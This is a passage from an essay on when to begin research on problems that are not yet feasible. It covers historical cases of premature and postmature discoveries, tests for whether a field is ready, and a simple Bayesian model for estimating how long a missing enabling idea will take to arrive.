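# When to Start Research on a Problem That Is Not Yet Feasible

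## The choice between starting, preparing and waiting

Some research problems attract interest long before anyone can do much about them. The field may lack a concept, method or instrument that even a very able researcher would need to make progress. A researcher can start on such a problem anyway, do something now that will help later, or work on other things and come back to it. Funders face the same choice.

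Richard Hamming, a mathematician who had spent thirty years at Bell Laboratories, gave a much-quoted rule in his 1986 talk *You And Your Research*. He urged researchers to work on important problems, but he called a problem important because there was a "reasonable attack" on it, not because solving it would have large consequences. Success with time travel, teleportation or antigravity would guarantee a Nobel Prize and a fortune, but he and his colleagues worked on none of them because they had no attack.

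Most people would rather call antigravity important but hopeless than unimportant, and the choice of word makes little practical difference. A year's work is worth what it is likely to add, which can be close to zero however valuable a solution would be. Examples like antigravity and time travel are a little too easy, though, because time travel may well be impossible, so researchers lose nothing by ignoring it. The choice is harder for problems that nearly everyone expects to be solved one day.

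The physicist Richard Feynman gave similar advice to a former student, Koichi Mano, who had described his own work as humble. In a letter reproduced on the website Farnam Street, Feynman told him that the worthwhile problems are those one can solve or help solve, "the ones you can really contribute something to". This test is looser than Hamming's because a person can contribute to a problem without having an attack on the whole of it. Much of the case for early work depends on such partial contributions being possible.

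### Three options

An enabling idea is a concept, method or tool without which work on a problem makes little progress. A field has reached readiness when a competent researcher has a workable line of attack. Charles Babbage's calculating machines, which the British Admiralty helped to pay for in the nineteenth century, illustrate both. Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher, discussed them in 1970 while asking whether the time had come for a large effort on machine intelligence. *Timing Technology*, an essay on why correct forecasts seldom make anyone rich, reproduces the passage. Michie judged the Admiralty's support "wasted money in terms of tangible return on investment". Babbage had everything a stored-program computer requires, he wrote, except a way to build fast switching elements, and most of a century passed before the vacuum tube provided one.

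Michie called this condition "unripe time", a term he took from Cornford's *Microcosmographia Academica* (1908), a guide for the young academic politician. The origin matters because people can also say "not yet" to avoid work they don't want to do.

Babbage could choose to start, prepare or wait. Starting means attacking the problem itself now in the hope of finding a way through, as Babbage did when he set out to build a practical machine. Preparing means doing work before the enabling idea exists so that people can use the idea sooner or better once it comes. Michie thought Babbage should have prepared by building a working model, with no pretence that it would pay its way. A successful demonstration, Michie wrote, might "just conceivably" have sped up progress a great deal when the vacuum tube came. Instead, the computer builders Eckert and Mauchly had to rediscover stored programs and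 conditional jumps, both of which Babbage had already designed. Waiting means leaving the problem alone with the intention of returning when the enabling idea exists. It differs from giving up because somebody has to notice when that happens.

Starting, preparing and waiting overlap. A failed start can become preparation if it leaves something others can use. Babbage's designs contained the right ideas but helped hardly anyone, because people forgot them.

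The choice depends partly on lead time, which is the time from starting serious work to having a usable result. In *Timing is Everything*, a column for the magazine *The Scientist*, Steven Wiley says this includes getting the experimental system to work, collecting data, writing up and publishing. This can take years, and a topic that was at the cutting edge at the start may be stale by the end. A long lead time is therefore a reason to begin early. But Wiley thinks being too early is the greater risk, because a scientist who publishes in an empty field may find that nobody reads the work.

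Decay is the rate at which early work loses its value because knowledge, tools or the problem change. Software written for a machine that nobody makes any more has lost almost all its value, while a theorem hardly decays at all, though it may turn out to address the wrong question.

The option value of waiting is what a person gains by keeping a decision open until she knows more. Economists study it in firms deciding when to buy new equipment. *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs* (2021) quotes Rosenberg's 1976 argument that where technology keeps changing, the best time to adopt an innovation depends heavily on which improvements people expect next. A firm that expects something better soon may wait, for fear of committing itself to practices about to go out of date. A researcher who spends three years building a laboratory around one method takes the same kind of risk. Waiting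 has option value only if she will learn something in the meantime that could change her choice.

The last quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If a hundred fields are closed on 1 January and each has a hazard rate of 5 per cent, about five will open by the end of December. When the rate is constant, the process is memoryless, so a field closed for thirty years is as likely to open this year as one closed for two. Standard models of technology adoption assume a constant rate, but *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs* departs from this assumption on the ground that developers release new technology when market conditions make it profitable. Similarly, a research idea may come sooner if more people look for it.

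### The argument for deferral

Hamming's rule tells a researcher to leave certain problems alone today. To get from there to a policy of deferral takes four premises:

1. Nobody has a workable attack on the problem now.
2. Work done without an attack mostly comes to nothing.
3. The researcher's time has better uses.
4. She can return soon enough once an attack exists.

If all four are true she should defer, and any one of them can fail while the others stand.

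It is hard to establish whether an attack exists, and experts have got it wrong (Michie notes that theory had convincingly ruled out transatlantic radio before Marconi tried it). An attack can also be missing for different reasons. *From ‘making lists’ to conducting ‘well-rounded’ studies*, an article on soil microbial ecology, draws on an older sociological account in which a problem becomes "do-able" when the experiment, the laboratory and the wider social world are aligned. The social world includes available funding and colleagues who see the value of the work. Lacking an idea is a reason to wait, but a researcher who lacks only money may just need to raise some.

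The claim that premature work fails has good evidence in some fields. *Timing Technology* describes decades of failure in virtual reality, which Jaron Lanier, one of its pioneers, attributes to the cost of sensors, displays and especially batteries. He estimates that companies probably spent more on failed consumer headsets, adjusted for inflation, than the roughly two billion dollars Facebook paid for the headset maker Oculus in 2014. No virtual reality project could have made those parts cheap. The claim is strongest in cases like this, where a project needs something that it can't produce itself.

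The case for waiting is much weaker where people find a way to attack the problem by working on it. Hamming himself remarked that many scientists who could not solve a problem got an important result by studying why not. But while the work is under way, researchers have trouble telling whether it will lead anywhere. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, notes that chasing a mirage wastes time and resources, but that there is no obvious sign to tell a researcher she is doing it. Nor can she simply ask the specialists. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Oculus, observed that virtual reality researchers had little wish to publish a paper concluding that they should not have a job for twenty years.

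Hamming passed on a remark by his department head, Hendrik Bode, that knowledge and productivity grow like compound interest. If that is right, a year in which a researcher learns little sets her back more than a year, because she also loses what she would have built on that year's learning. How much she gives up by staying with a problem that is not yet feasible depends on her alternatives. She gives up a lot if she has a second problem that she is good at and making progress on, and much less if her other projects are dull.

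A researcher who plans to wait can easily fail to return in time. Luckey claimed that someone could have built his headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, and by the middle of 2008 for about $500, and that nobody was paying attention. He has an obvious interest in telling the story that way, but if he is even roughly right, the parts were good enough for years before anybody used them. Such a delay deprives the public of the product for those years, and a researcher who returns late may find that a rival has already solved the problem.

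### What unpredictability changes

The choice is harder because the enabling idea seldom comes on a known date. Returns on research arrive "erratically and unpredictably", according to Physics World. The magazine's example is the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found it in 1964 as noise they could not eliminate from their receiver.

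Some philosophers hold that the future of science is unpredictable in principle. *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science* (2023), a post that disputes this received view, presents two of the arguments for it. The first is that a forecaster has only today's concepts, and a radical discovery may bring new ones. The second is that she needs good grounds for a theory before she can use it to predict a discovery. If the theory implies something she does not yet believe, her grounds are insufficient, and once the discovery supplies them, there is nothing left to predict. Even if they are sound, these arguments concern what people will discover more than whether a field will open. Virtual reality researchers, for example, could expect better screens without knowing how anyone would make them. *Timing Technology* describes a similar difference in a 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab, whose visionaries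 were remarkably accurate about what was coming but often wrong by years about when.

A researcher may not know when the enabling idea will come or what form it will take, and these two unknowns affect different parts of the argument for waiting.

A researcher who doesn't know when a problem will become feasible can't schedule her return to it, which makes a promise to return soon enough harder to keep. She can still plan to return when she sees a signal that the problem is becoming feasible, and this requires a way of noticing the signal but no forecast. Hamming described great scientists who kept ten or twenty important problems in mind and dropped everything else when a new idea bore on one of them. Watching takes time, though, and the lead time after the signal is no shorter. Not knowing the date also makes it hard to prepare at the right moment, and preparation finished thirty years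 early may have decayed by the time anyone needs it.

However, not knowing what form the idea will take gives more reason to think that early work will come to nothing. A researcher in this position cannot tell which skills, data or instruments the idea will require, and she may prepare for an approach that never comes. This is less of a problem for early work that would be useful for many possible ideas.

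If a problem has no line of attack today, the unpredictability of future progress doesn't change that, though an attack could appear without warning. This unpredictability slightly strengthens the case for deferring the problem in favor of other work, because the wait could be very long. Other research also has erratic returns, but a researcher whose problem has a line of attack can at least start work now.

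People therefore use the same uncertainty about when an idea will come to argue both for preparing, because it could come any day, and for working on something else, because it could take fifty years. Choosing between these options requires knowing how much work it takes to stay ready, how quickly readiness decays, and how much it would help when the idea arrives.

### A running example

Suppose a researcher is interested in a problem that ten years of serious work have failed to make feasible. Before that work began, she guessed there was an even chance that the enabling idea would come within ten years. Being ready when it comes would be worth three years of her ordinary output to her.

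The ten years without success are no great surprise, since she gave them a probability of one half, but it is less obvious what she should infer from them. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who can spend resources to think up new approaches and who divides her effort among those she has. Each approach is either valid or flawed. A flawed approach never succeeds, and a valid one succeeds at a higher hazard rate if the problem is easy than if it is hard. She can't observe whether an approach is valid or how hard the problem is, so each failure is some evidence that the approach is flawed and some evidence that the problem is hard.

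If the solver knew how hard the problem was, she would never return to an approach she had abandoned. Wu shows that when she does not know, the best policy alternates between new approaches and old ones. Failures on the newer approaches are evidence that the problem is hard, and even a valid approach can take a long time to succeed on a hard problem, so she may have dropped the earlier ones too soon.

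Wu's solver can succeed only through her own effort, but in the running example the enabling idea may come from another field, as cheap screens did for virtual reality. Ten years of failed attempts are good evidence about the approaches people tried, but rather poor evidence about how fast neighbouring fields are moving.

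## Judging whether a field is ready for work

After ten years of failed attempts, a researcher deciding whether to continue may be unable to tell whether her problem is merely hard or whether the field still lacks something it needs. Two well-known scientists proposed tests of readiness in the 1960s, and there are enough past judgments of readiness, many of them wrong, to show where such tests fail.

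### Medawar's and Weinberg's tests

The biologist Peter Medawar called research "the art of the soluble", adapting the saying that politics is the art of the possible, and used the phrase as the title of a 1967 book of essays. "Good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve," he wrote (quoted in Taylor, 1991, *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble*). He reasoned that their job is to solve problems, and that nobody admires them for failing at one beyond their competence. He thought this explained why some of the most important problems in biology were not yet on the agenda.

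The test is close to Hamming's rule about having an attack. It has an obvious weakness in the words "they think", since two good scientists can apply it to the same problem and disagree. In Edge's *What Questions Are You Asking Yourself?* (1998), the evolutionary biologist George Williams said that Medawar's definition might be formally correct but didn't help anyone find out what science is. He agreed that a problem has to be soluble to be scientifically important, and his example of an insoluble one was how many angels can dance on a pinhead. Readiness concerns problems that people can't solve now but may be able to solve later.

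In a 1963 essay reprinted in *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*, Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposed criteria for dividing government money between scientific fields. His two "internal" criteria were whether the field is "ready for exploitation" and whether its scientists are competent. He thought only experts who know the field and its people could judge these. His "external" criteria concerned what the work would do for technology, for neighbouring sciences and for society. He gave the external criteria more weight, so a field could be entirely ready and still deserve little money.

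Weinberg then graded five fields, and *Criteria for scientific choice I, II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the grades in full. Molecular biology got the highest mark for ripeness because biologists were cracking the genetic code and reporting a stunning success almost every month. High-energy physicists had endless interesting things to do and knew how to do them, but Weinberg marked their field down because it occupied brilliant people and did little for anyone else. The behavioural sciences had able workers and important questions, but he doubted that these workers could "see clearly how to attack the important problems".

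A confused field can still be ready for work. In an essay in the *FGLS reading package*, the particle physicist Steven Weinberg recalls a student in the 1960s who preferred general relativity because particle physics seemed like a mess. Weinberg thought the mess was a good reason to choose particle physics, and he advises students to "go for the messes". A field with many results that nobody can reconcile may be very ready, because a new idea would have something to explain. It is a worse sign when a field has hardly any results that its own members trust.

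### Asking what is missing

"Soluble" and "ready" are verdicts, and a researcher can do more with the reasons behind them. She can ask three things:

1. What exactly is missing?
2. Is it a concept, a measurement or a cheaper component?
3. What stopped the last attempt, and has that changed?

Weinberg's remarks on crewed spaceflight show how much the first two questions add. He called its ripeness "somewhat unclear", and his reasons are more useful than that verdict. Rockets and communications were good and improving, but nobody had sufficiently explored how well people tolerate radiation and weightlessness. The space programme could make those measurements itself. The behavioural sciences, in his view, lacked generally accepted points of departure, which are concepts that funding does not reliably produce.

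A missing component is a different case, because somebody else may be about to make it. Weinberg thought it "rather overrated" to solve a technological problem by waiting for a lucky by-product of some unrelated field. Virtual reality is a counterexample, since its displays came from the telephone industry, but he may well be right about the usual case. A researcher who waits for a component should at least be able to say who is working on it and why.

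Answering the third question requires knowing why the earlier attempt failed, and people often settle for a plausible explanation. Videophones appeared at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and then failed to replace telephones. A popular explanation was that nobody wants to put on makeup before answering a call. *Timing Technology* describes the author's aunt using a smartphone in 2012 to video chat with her daughter half a continent away, and concludes that the early videophones weren't good enough. Anyone who believed the makeup explanation would have had no reason to reconsider videophones when cameras and networks improved.

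In the running example, the significance of the ten years of failure depends on why the attempts failed. If they all failed because an instrument was too insensitive, and the instrument is now a hundred times more sensitive, they are weak evidence about the next attempt. If nobody knows why they failed, she cannot tell whether anything relevant has changed.

### Premature discoveries

A field may be able to produce a result before it can use it. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular geneticist Gunther Stent asked whether calling a discovery "ahead of its time" explains anything or only restates that people neglected it. He proposed a criterion that does not depend on neglect, by which a discovery is premature if nobody can connect its implications "by a series of simple logical steps to canonical, or generally accepted, knowledge".

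His main case was Oswald Avery's work on the bacterium that causes pneumonia. One strain had lost the ability to make the capsule that protects the bacterium from an infected animal's defences. When Avery and two colleagues added an extract from the normal strain, some of the bacteria regained the ability. In 1944 the three showed that the active substance in the extract was DNA, which suggested that genes are made of DNA. But most biologists then thought DNA was four units repeating in a fixed order, and such a molecule could not carry hereditary information, so they believed that proteins carried it.

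According to Stent, geneticists knew of Avery's result but could do little with it. At a 1950 symposium for the fiftieth anniversary of genetics, only one of twenty essayists discussed it more than in passing. By then the biochemist Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of DNA's four units differ between species, so their sequence might carry information after all. Opinion shifted to DNA almost at once after Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found in 1952 that, when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80 per cent of the virus's DNA goes in and at least 80 per cent of its protein stays outside.

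Avery's experiment was feasible in 1944, and it worked, but the field still lacked a better account of DNA's chemistry, which other people supplied over the next eight years. A researcher who starts early therefore also has to ask whether anyone could build on her result. Wiley's warning about publishing in an empty field concerns the same risk.

### Postmature discoveries

In the opposite case, a field is ready but nobody works on it. Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, call a discovery postmature if scientists could have made it earlier with the methods they had, understood it in the terms of the time, and appreciated its implications.

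Their case is sex in bacteria, or recombination, in which two bacteria produce offspring with genes from both. Lederberg, one of the two authors, had discovered it with Edward Tatum in 1946. He and Tatum used strains with different nutritional defects, so that offspring able to grow without the nutrients their parents needed would show that the strains had combined their genes. Lederberg arrived at Tatum's laboratory in March and saw recombination in early May.

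Zuckerman and Lederberg argue that the investigation was feasible in principle by 1908, when a researcher named Browning had already used drug resistance to mark strains. They give several reasons why nobody succeeded for 38 years:

- In 1875 the botanist Ferdinand Cohn had classified bacteria as Schizomycetes, or "fission fungi", and the name itself told every student that they reproduce only by splitting.
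- Robert Koch's method of growing pure cultures made bacteriologists so wary of contamination that they tended to dismiss any report of variation as a dirty dish.
- Bacteriologists worked mainly on disease, while geneticists worked on larger organisms whose crosses they could easily see, so the question belonged to neither group.

A negative result would also have meant very little, because only about 5 per cent of strains of *E. coli*, the species they used, show recombination with the techniques of 1946. Lederberg could accept those odds because he was a medical student and did not need a publishable thesis, and Tatum could because he had plenty of other projects and this one was cheap.

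The chemist Linus Pauling said he could have found the alpha helix, a basic structure in proteins, eleven years earlier than he did, with a few hours' work. He had been busy with problems that seemed more important and more feasible.

The claim about 1908 may be too strong. Lederberg himself had given a different account of when the field became ready thirty-three years earlier, much closer to the events. He wrote that a number of people had looked for recombination since 1908, but that in most cases their biological materials were not adequate for a definitive test (Lederberg, 1953). He credited the discovery to nutritional mutants, which were easy to isolate and gave a clear answer. On that account, the field lacked the necessary tool for much of the period, and the discovery was a few years late at most.

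Lederberg's experience also fits poorly with Stent's view. He heard about Avery's work as a student in New York and read the paper promptly, and it led him to ask how bacteria pass on genes. So at least one geneticist could use the result within two years. He drafted a *Reply to Gunther Stent on Alleged 'Prematurity' of the Work of Avery*, which *Scientific American* did not publish. Wyatt (1975), in *Knowledge and Prematurity*, asked why Avery's demonstration had not led at once to a new way of thinking, and Hook (2002) collected papers on Stent's idea in *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*. The discovery was probably premature for most geneticists but usable by a few who had an unusual mix of interests. If so, readiness can vary between researchers, and an outsider who knows two fields may find a problem workable when specialists in either one do not.

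### Judgments that were too pessimistic

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, spoke in Leicester about transforming one element into another. *Nature*'s report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), includes his warning that hopes of getting power from these transformations were "the merest moonshine". Accounts of his wording differ on whether the claim covered the future. One newspaper version limits it to present means and knowledge, while another version has him say that commercial use was unlikely ever to come.

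Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently left Germany, read about the speech in London. He later recalled realizing, as he crossed a street, that if an element split when it absorbed one neutron and released two in the process, a large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent on the laws of such a reaction.

Rutherford's argument was sound for the method he had in mind. At the same meeting, Cockcroft and Walton described an apparatus that fired protons at light elements and broke them up. Protons and nuclei both carry positive charge and repel each other, so the method uses far more energy than it releases. A physicist interviewed by Web of Stories remembered Rutherford spending twenty minutes or more of a lecture on how hard it is to bring nuclei close together. A neutron has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it. Physicists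 already had neutrons, and *Nature*'s report of the Leicester talk predicts that they would prove "a very powerful weapon of research".

Atomic power was not ready in 1933. Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but didn't know which element would sustain one. His first candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He guessed that testing all ninety-two elements would cost £2,000, but he had trouble interesting physicists in the idea. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. Rutherford was right that nobody could yet build a power source, though he was wrong if he meant that nobody ever would. He also missed that a cheap and well-defined search was already possible. His critics could discover this because he gave a specific reason, which they could check for gaps, rather than just expressing general pessimism.

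Palmer Luckey claims that someone could have built his virtual reality headset in 2007, which would make it postmature, whereas Jaron Lanier blames the price of components for the delay. Both could be right about different years. Lanier's example is head tracking. Early systems needed a magnetic, ultrasonic or optical reference point in the room to work out where the user was looking. Later headsets could do it with a camera and calculations that would once have been far too expensive. Lanier's explanation therefore holds for the 1980s and most of the 1990s.

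The evidence for 2007 is weaker. *Timing Technology* credits the smartphone industry with the small, sharp screens, which that industry had barely begun to make in bulk by then. A hobbyist might have assembled a good headset from expensive parts a few years before a company could sell one at a profit. The field may therefore have been ready at Luckey's date for a researcher who only needed a working prototype, though a company that needed a product would have had to wait longer.

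### Judgments that were too optimistic

Weinberg mentions a costly misjudgment from his own field. In 1952 the United States began a fairly large effort to control nuclear fusion because people thought success was much closer than it was. More than seventy years later, no fusion plant sells electricity.

In artificial intelligence the mistake was subtler. In a 1970 article in which he also blamed hardware for Babbage's failure, Donald Michie reported on a poll he had taken the year before. Most of the researchers expected machines with general intelligence in ten to a hundred years, and Michie found "fair agreement that the chief obstacles are not hardware limitations". *Timing Technology* points out that the range of dates was not bad, but the statement about hardware was badly wrong. Judging by the later success of neural networks, the computing resources of the time fell short by a factor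 of at least a million.

The factor of a million depends on the method that eventually worked, and another method might have needed less. The researchers of 1969 were surely also short of ideas. Still, although they were roughly right about the date, they were wrong about what was missing, and that mattered for what they should have done. If concepts are the main obstacle, it is reasonable to hire more people to think. If the main obstacle is computing power, which gets cheaper every year whatever the researchers do, much of that effort is early, and they would do better to work on things that will still be useful when computers are powerful enough.

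The 1971 debate over a crash programme against cancer was also about missing knowledge. President Nixon asked for the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken people to the moon, and Congress passed the National Cancer Act that December. Critics replied that the moon programme's engineers already had the physics they needed, whereas nobody yet understood what makes a cell cancerous. In 1963, Weinberg had expected molecular biology to provide the insights needed to tackle cancer and wanted to fund more graduate students and research fellows in that field.

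The critics were right about the comparison with the moon landing, but cancer is many diseases, and some were readier for work than others. In 1971 doctors could already cure some children with leukaemia by combining drugs, but they could do little for most tumours that had spread. The question of whether "cancer research" was ready therefore had no single answer. The programme is also hard to judge in hindsight, because it funded basic biology as well as treatment.

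### Why experts are poor witnesses

The people in a field know it best, but they have reasons to give a biased answer about whether it is ready. The most obvious reason is money, as in Luckey's remark about researchers who would not publish themselves out of a job. *Timing Technology* describes how the Japanese government built large research complexes for virtual reality while little was happening in the United States. One American researcher moved to Japan to work there, so he would have been unlikely to conclude later that the work had started too soon.

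Weinberg saw the same fault in the American system of expert panels, where "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same". Members of a panel on oceanography are passionate about the subject, so they recommend more of it. His own grades illustrate the problem, since he ran a nuclear laboratory and called nuclear energy "very ripe". He thought that with a tenth of the effort then going into crewed spaceflight, engineers could in ten or fifteen years develop reactors to unlock a nearly unlimited store of fuel. Such reactors still supply very little of the world's electricity, but no government spent quite what he asked for, so his estimate was never fairly tested.

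Experts can also be too pessimistic, particularly about approaches they have never tried. Martinus Beijerinck, a Dutch microbiologist, rejected much of the orthodoxy about bacteria and developed forerunners of the methods that later revealed recombination. Zuckerman and Lederberg consider him the person of his time most likely to have discovered it, but he never looked for it because he too accepted that bacteria reproduced only by splitting.

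Michael Polanyi gave a respectable defence of this conservatism, although he was one of its victims. From 1914 to 1916 he published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, with good experimental support. The leading authorities thought it ridiculous, and scientists rediscovered it only in the 1950s. Polanyi believed that he would have lost his career had he kept defending it. Yet, as Stent reports, he held that science could not have avoided the mistake. He argued that scientists have to presume that evidence against the accepted picture is faulty, because most of it is, and they would get nothing done if they investigated all of it.

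A researcher can still learn from experts who are biased. Weinberg suggested that every panel include people from neighbouring fields, who understand the work but don't depend on it for their living. She can also give extra weight to testimony that goes against the expert's own interest. Luckey found a few virtual reality researchers who had written that the headsets of the day were too heavy, too slow and too expensive, and they were right. She will usually learn more by asking an expert what equipment or result he would need, and what went wrong last time, than by asking whether the field is ready. Self-interest and habit bias his answer to that last question most, and it is the one she can't check.

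### The trouble with famous cases

Almost everyone who writes about readiness relies on stories like these, which are a biased sample. Suppose leading scientists dismiss a hundred ideas as hopeless and are right about 95 of them. Nobody writes a history of the 95, but the other five become anecdotes about experts who were blind to a good idea. A reader who knows only the anecdotes will think experts are always wrong, when in this example they are right 95 per cent of the time. Rutherford's remark is famous because Szilard's work and what followed showed that it was wrong.

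Selection also works in the other direction. People forget most of the projects that started too early and failed, and *Timing Technology* notes that the few survivors then look as though they were bound to succeed. Steven Weinberg advised students to go for the messes, but he had helped to sort one out, and physicists whose fields stayed messy throughout their careers give fewer talks to students.

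Hindsight also makes the missing piece look more obvious than it was. *Nature*'s remark about the promise of neutrons for research seems striking now that neutrons have released atomic power, but the same report dismissed all hope of power from transmutation. Zuckerman and Lederberg admit that postmaturity is a matter of "retrospective conjecture", since it depends on what people could have done but did not.

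Stent thought that his criterion avoided this problem and could be applied to current findings. His example was a set of experiments that seemed to show one animal acquiring another's memories through an injection of tissue extract. Neurophysiologists had hardly bothered to check them, which he thought reasonable because no chain of inference linked the result to what anyone knew about the brain. But he added that the theory was premature "whether true or false". By his criterion, Avery's finding about DNA was premature in 1944 even though it was correct, and so was the memory-transfer result in 1972, which other laboratories had trouble repeating. A researcher can use the criterion to recognize that her field is not ready to use a result, but she has to find out by other means whether the result is correct.

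## Forecasting when the missing idea will arrive

A researcher who knows roughly what her field lacks will next want to know when it will arrive. The prediction she needs is fairly modest, though philosophers who hold that science is unpredictable in principle would tell her that nobody can say.

### Popper's argument

Karl Popper gave the best-known version of their argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By historicism he meant the view that social scientists can find laws of history and use them to foretell its course. He argued roughly as follows:

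1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second step matters most here. Popper defended it informally by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Suppose a biologist in 1945 had predicted, with good reasons, that scientists would find in 1953 that DNA is a double helix in which each strand can serve as a template for the other. She would already have made the discovery herself. Popper also claimed to have proved that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results, and he extended the proof to whole societies of predictors.

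Popper's argument is a good one against predicting the content of a discovery, but it doesn't rule out giving a probability for the date. An insurer can estimate how many houses in a city will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, a forecaster can give a 5 per cent chance that someone will find the missing idea this year without knowing any part of it. Popper himself wrote that his argument did not exclude every kind of social prediction.

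The argument still poses a problem for the source of the forecaster's 5 per cent. She probably based the figure on how often such ideas came in the past, and that frequency depends on what people know. A new instrument could double it, and she can't foresee the instrument. So she can state a probability, but she cannot be sure that the rate behind it will last.

Willis's *Making Our Own Luck* describes a team that claims to have predicted breakthroughs from patterns in publications. The team sorted about 18 million biomedical papers into roughly 50,000 topics and traced 21 famous breakthroughs back through the years before they won prizes. Each began with a burst of papers on a fast-changing topic, and many of those papers quickly became influential. The team then searched 1994 to 1997 for the same pattern and found 18 cases, 17 of which it could trace forward to a breakthrough. According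 to Willis, the pattern appears on average five years before the discovery.

One of Willis's own cases suggests that this is not a counterexample to Popper. In 1994, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues identified a gene involved in obesity, and in 1995 three papers showed that its product, the hormone leptin, regulates appetite. The pattern appears in the data for 1996, after the idea that opened the field had already arrived. Willis similarly explains the pattern as scientists moving towards a foundational advance that somebody has just made. The method could help a researcher notice that a field is opening, but an obesity researcher in 1985 could not have used it to predict that the gene would be identified nine years later.

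We can also learn little from the 17 out of 18 about how many breakthroughs the method missed, and Willis's team defines breakthroughs broadly. They count a set of questionnaires on the quality of life of people with HIV, for which they could find no significant recognition.

### Right about what, wrong about when

In *Timing Technology*, Gwern Branwen argues that forecasters foresee technologies correctly but misjudge their dates. His main evidence is Stewart Brand's 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab, which describes what the lab's staff were building and what they expected to follow. Reading it some thirty years later, Branwen recognised ordinary life in the 1990s and 2000s on every other page, from broadband to pocket-sized computers. Yet hardly any of the people in the book made a fortune from being right. An analyst Branwen quotes expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and was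 "disappointed over and over again" before they suddenly took off.

This evidence is limited because Branwen did not score the book by listing its predictions, deciding what would count as a success and counting the failures. A reader who knows how things turned out will notice the passages that fit and overlook the ones that don't. The evidence also comes from a single book about an unusually celebrated laboratory.

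Some of his other examples are more about business than feasibility. Pets.com failed at selling pet food online, and Chewy later built a multi-billion-dollar company on the same idea, but customers could already order from Pets.com without any new invention.

A founder also needs a much more accurate date than a researcher does, because launching five years early can ruin a company. A researcher choosing between a problem likely to become feasible in ten years and one likely to take fifty can tolerate an error of five. Branwen's pattern, if it is general, is therefore fairly good news for her, because it suggests that people can often tell which missing ideas will arrive. She can also narrow down the date where progress follows a steady trend, as with Moore's law for computer chips, but most missing ideas have no such trend.

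### Turning years of failure into a probability

Without a trend, she can still work from two numbers. The first is her starting guess, which she expresses as the number of years, *b*, within which she gave the idea an even chance of arriving. The second is the number of years, *T*, that have since passed without success. The chance that she will have to wait more than *t* further years is then

(*b* + *T*) / (*b* + *T* + *t*).

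In other words, she treats the starting guess as if it were *b* years of failure that she had already watched. The formula comes from the following steps:

1. Suppose that the idea has a constant hazard rate *h*. If she knew *h*, the chance of getting through *t* more years without the idea would be e^(−*ht*).
2. She doesn't know *h*, so she spreads her belief over all possible values, with density *b*e^(−*bh*). Low rates are the most likely, and the average rate is 1/*b*. Statisticians call this a gamma prior with shape 1.
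3. Each year of failure counts against the high rates, because a high rate would probably have produced the idea by now. After *T* years her belief has the same form as before, with *b* + *T* in place of *b*.
4. Averaging e^(−*ht*) over this new belief gives the formula.

In the running example, the researcher gave the idea an even chance of arriving within ten years, and ten years of work have failed to produce it, so *b* and *T* are both 10. The chance of waiting more than *t* further years is 20/(20 + *t*), which gives a median wait of 20 years. The 80 per cent range runs from about 2 to 180 years, with a 10 per cent chance of a shorter wait and a 10 per cent chance of a longer one. The present hazard rate is 1/(*b* + *T*), or 5 per cent a year.

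Before the work began, the hazard rate was 10 per cent and the median wait was ten years. After a decade of failure, the hazard rate is 5 per cent and the median wait from now is twenty years. This moderate change may surprise people who feel that after so long the idea must be due. It should also surprise anyone who would give up, since there is still a one-in-three chance that the idea will arrive in the next ten years.

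The median wait is finite, but the average is infinite, so there is no finite "expected" arrival date. She assigns a small probability to hazard rates so close to zero that the idea would take thousands of years to arrive, and these cases dominate the average.

### When the assumptions fail

A higher shape for the prior means that the researcher was surer about the hazard rate when she started. In every row of this table, she initially gave the idea a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and ten years have passed without it.

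| Her belief about the rate at the start | Hazard rate now | Median further wait | 80 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of it | 6.9% | 10 years | 1.5 to 33 years |
| Shape 2 | 5.9% | 14 years | 1.8 to 74 years |
| Shape 1 | 5.0% | 20 years | 2.2 to 180 years |
| Shape ½ | 3.8% | 40 years | 3.1 to 1,320 years |

If she was certain of the rate, she learned nothing about it from ten years of failure, and her median wait is still ten years. The less certain she was, the more she learns from the failure. The near end of the range barely changes from row to row, while the far end changes by a factor of forty. She can therefore put some trust in a statement like "about 5 per cent this year", whichever row she uses, but a statement about the next century mostly reflects the prior she picked.

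The true hazard rate may also change over time. Neighbouring fields may be improving the tools her problem needs, which would raise the rate. If she knew the rate was constant at 5 per cent, the median wait would be 14 years, with a 90 per cent chance of the idea arriving within 46. If she knew it was 5 per cent now but doubling every decade, the median would be just under 10 years and the 90 per cent point 21 years. A rising rate mainly removes the very long waits. The rate can also fall, for instance if funders lose interest and people leave the field.

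The idea may also not exist. Suppose she had given this a 20 per cent chance at the start and used the formula only for the remaining 80 per cent. Ten years of failure would raise the 20 per cent to 33 per cent, and the median wait would be 60 years instead of 20. The plain formula leaves out doubts about whether a problem is soluble, and even fairly small doubts change the forecast a lot.

She also has to decide what counts as a year of failure. Ten years of two people working on the problem in their spare time count for less than ten years of serious work. If somebody has since removed whatever made the attempts fail, she might set *T* to 2, which gives a median wait of 12 years and a hazard rate of about 8 per cent.

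### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

The starting guess, *b*, has been arbitrary so far. A better guess would be based on how long similar problems took. Mathematicians have an unusually clear record of this because they state conjectures precisely and usually agree on when someone has proved or refuted them.

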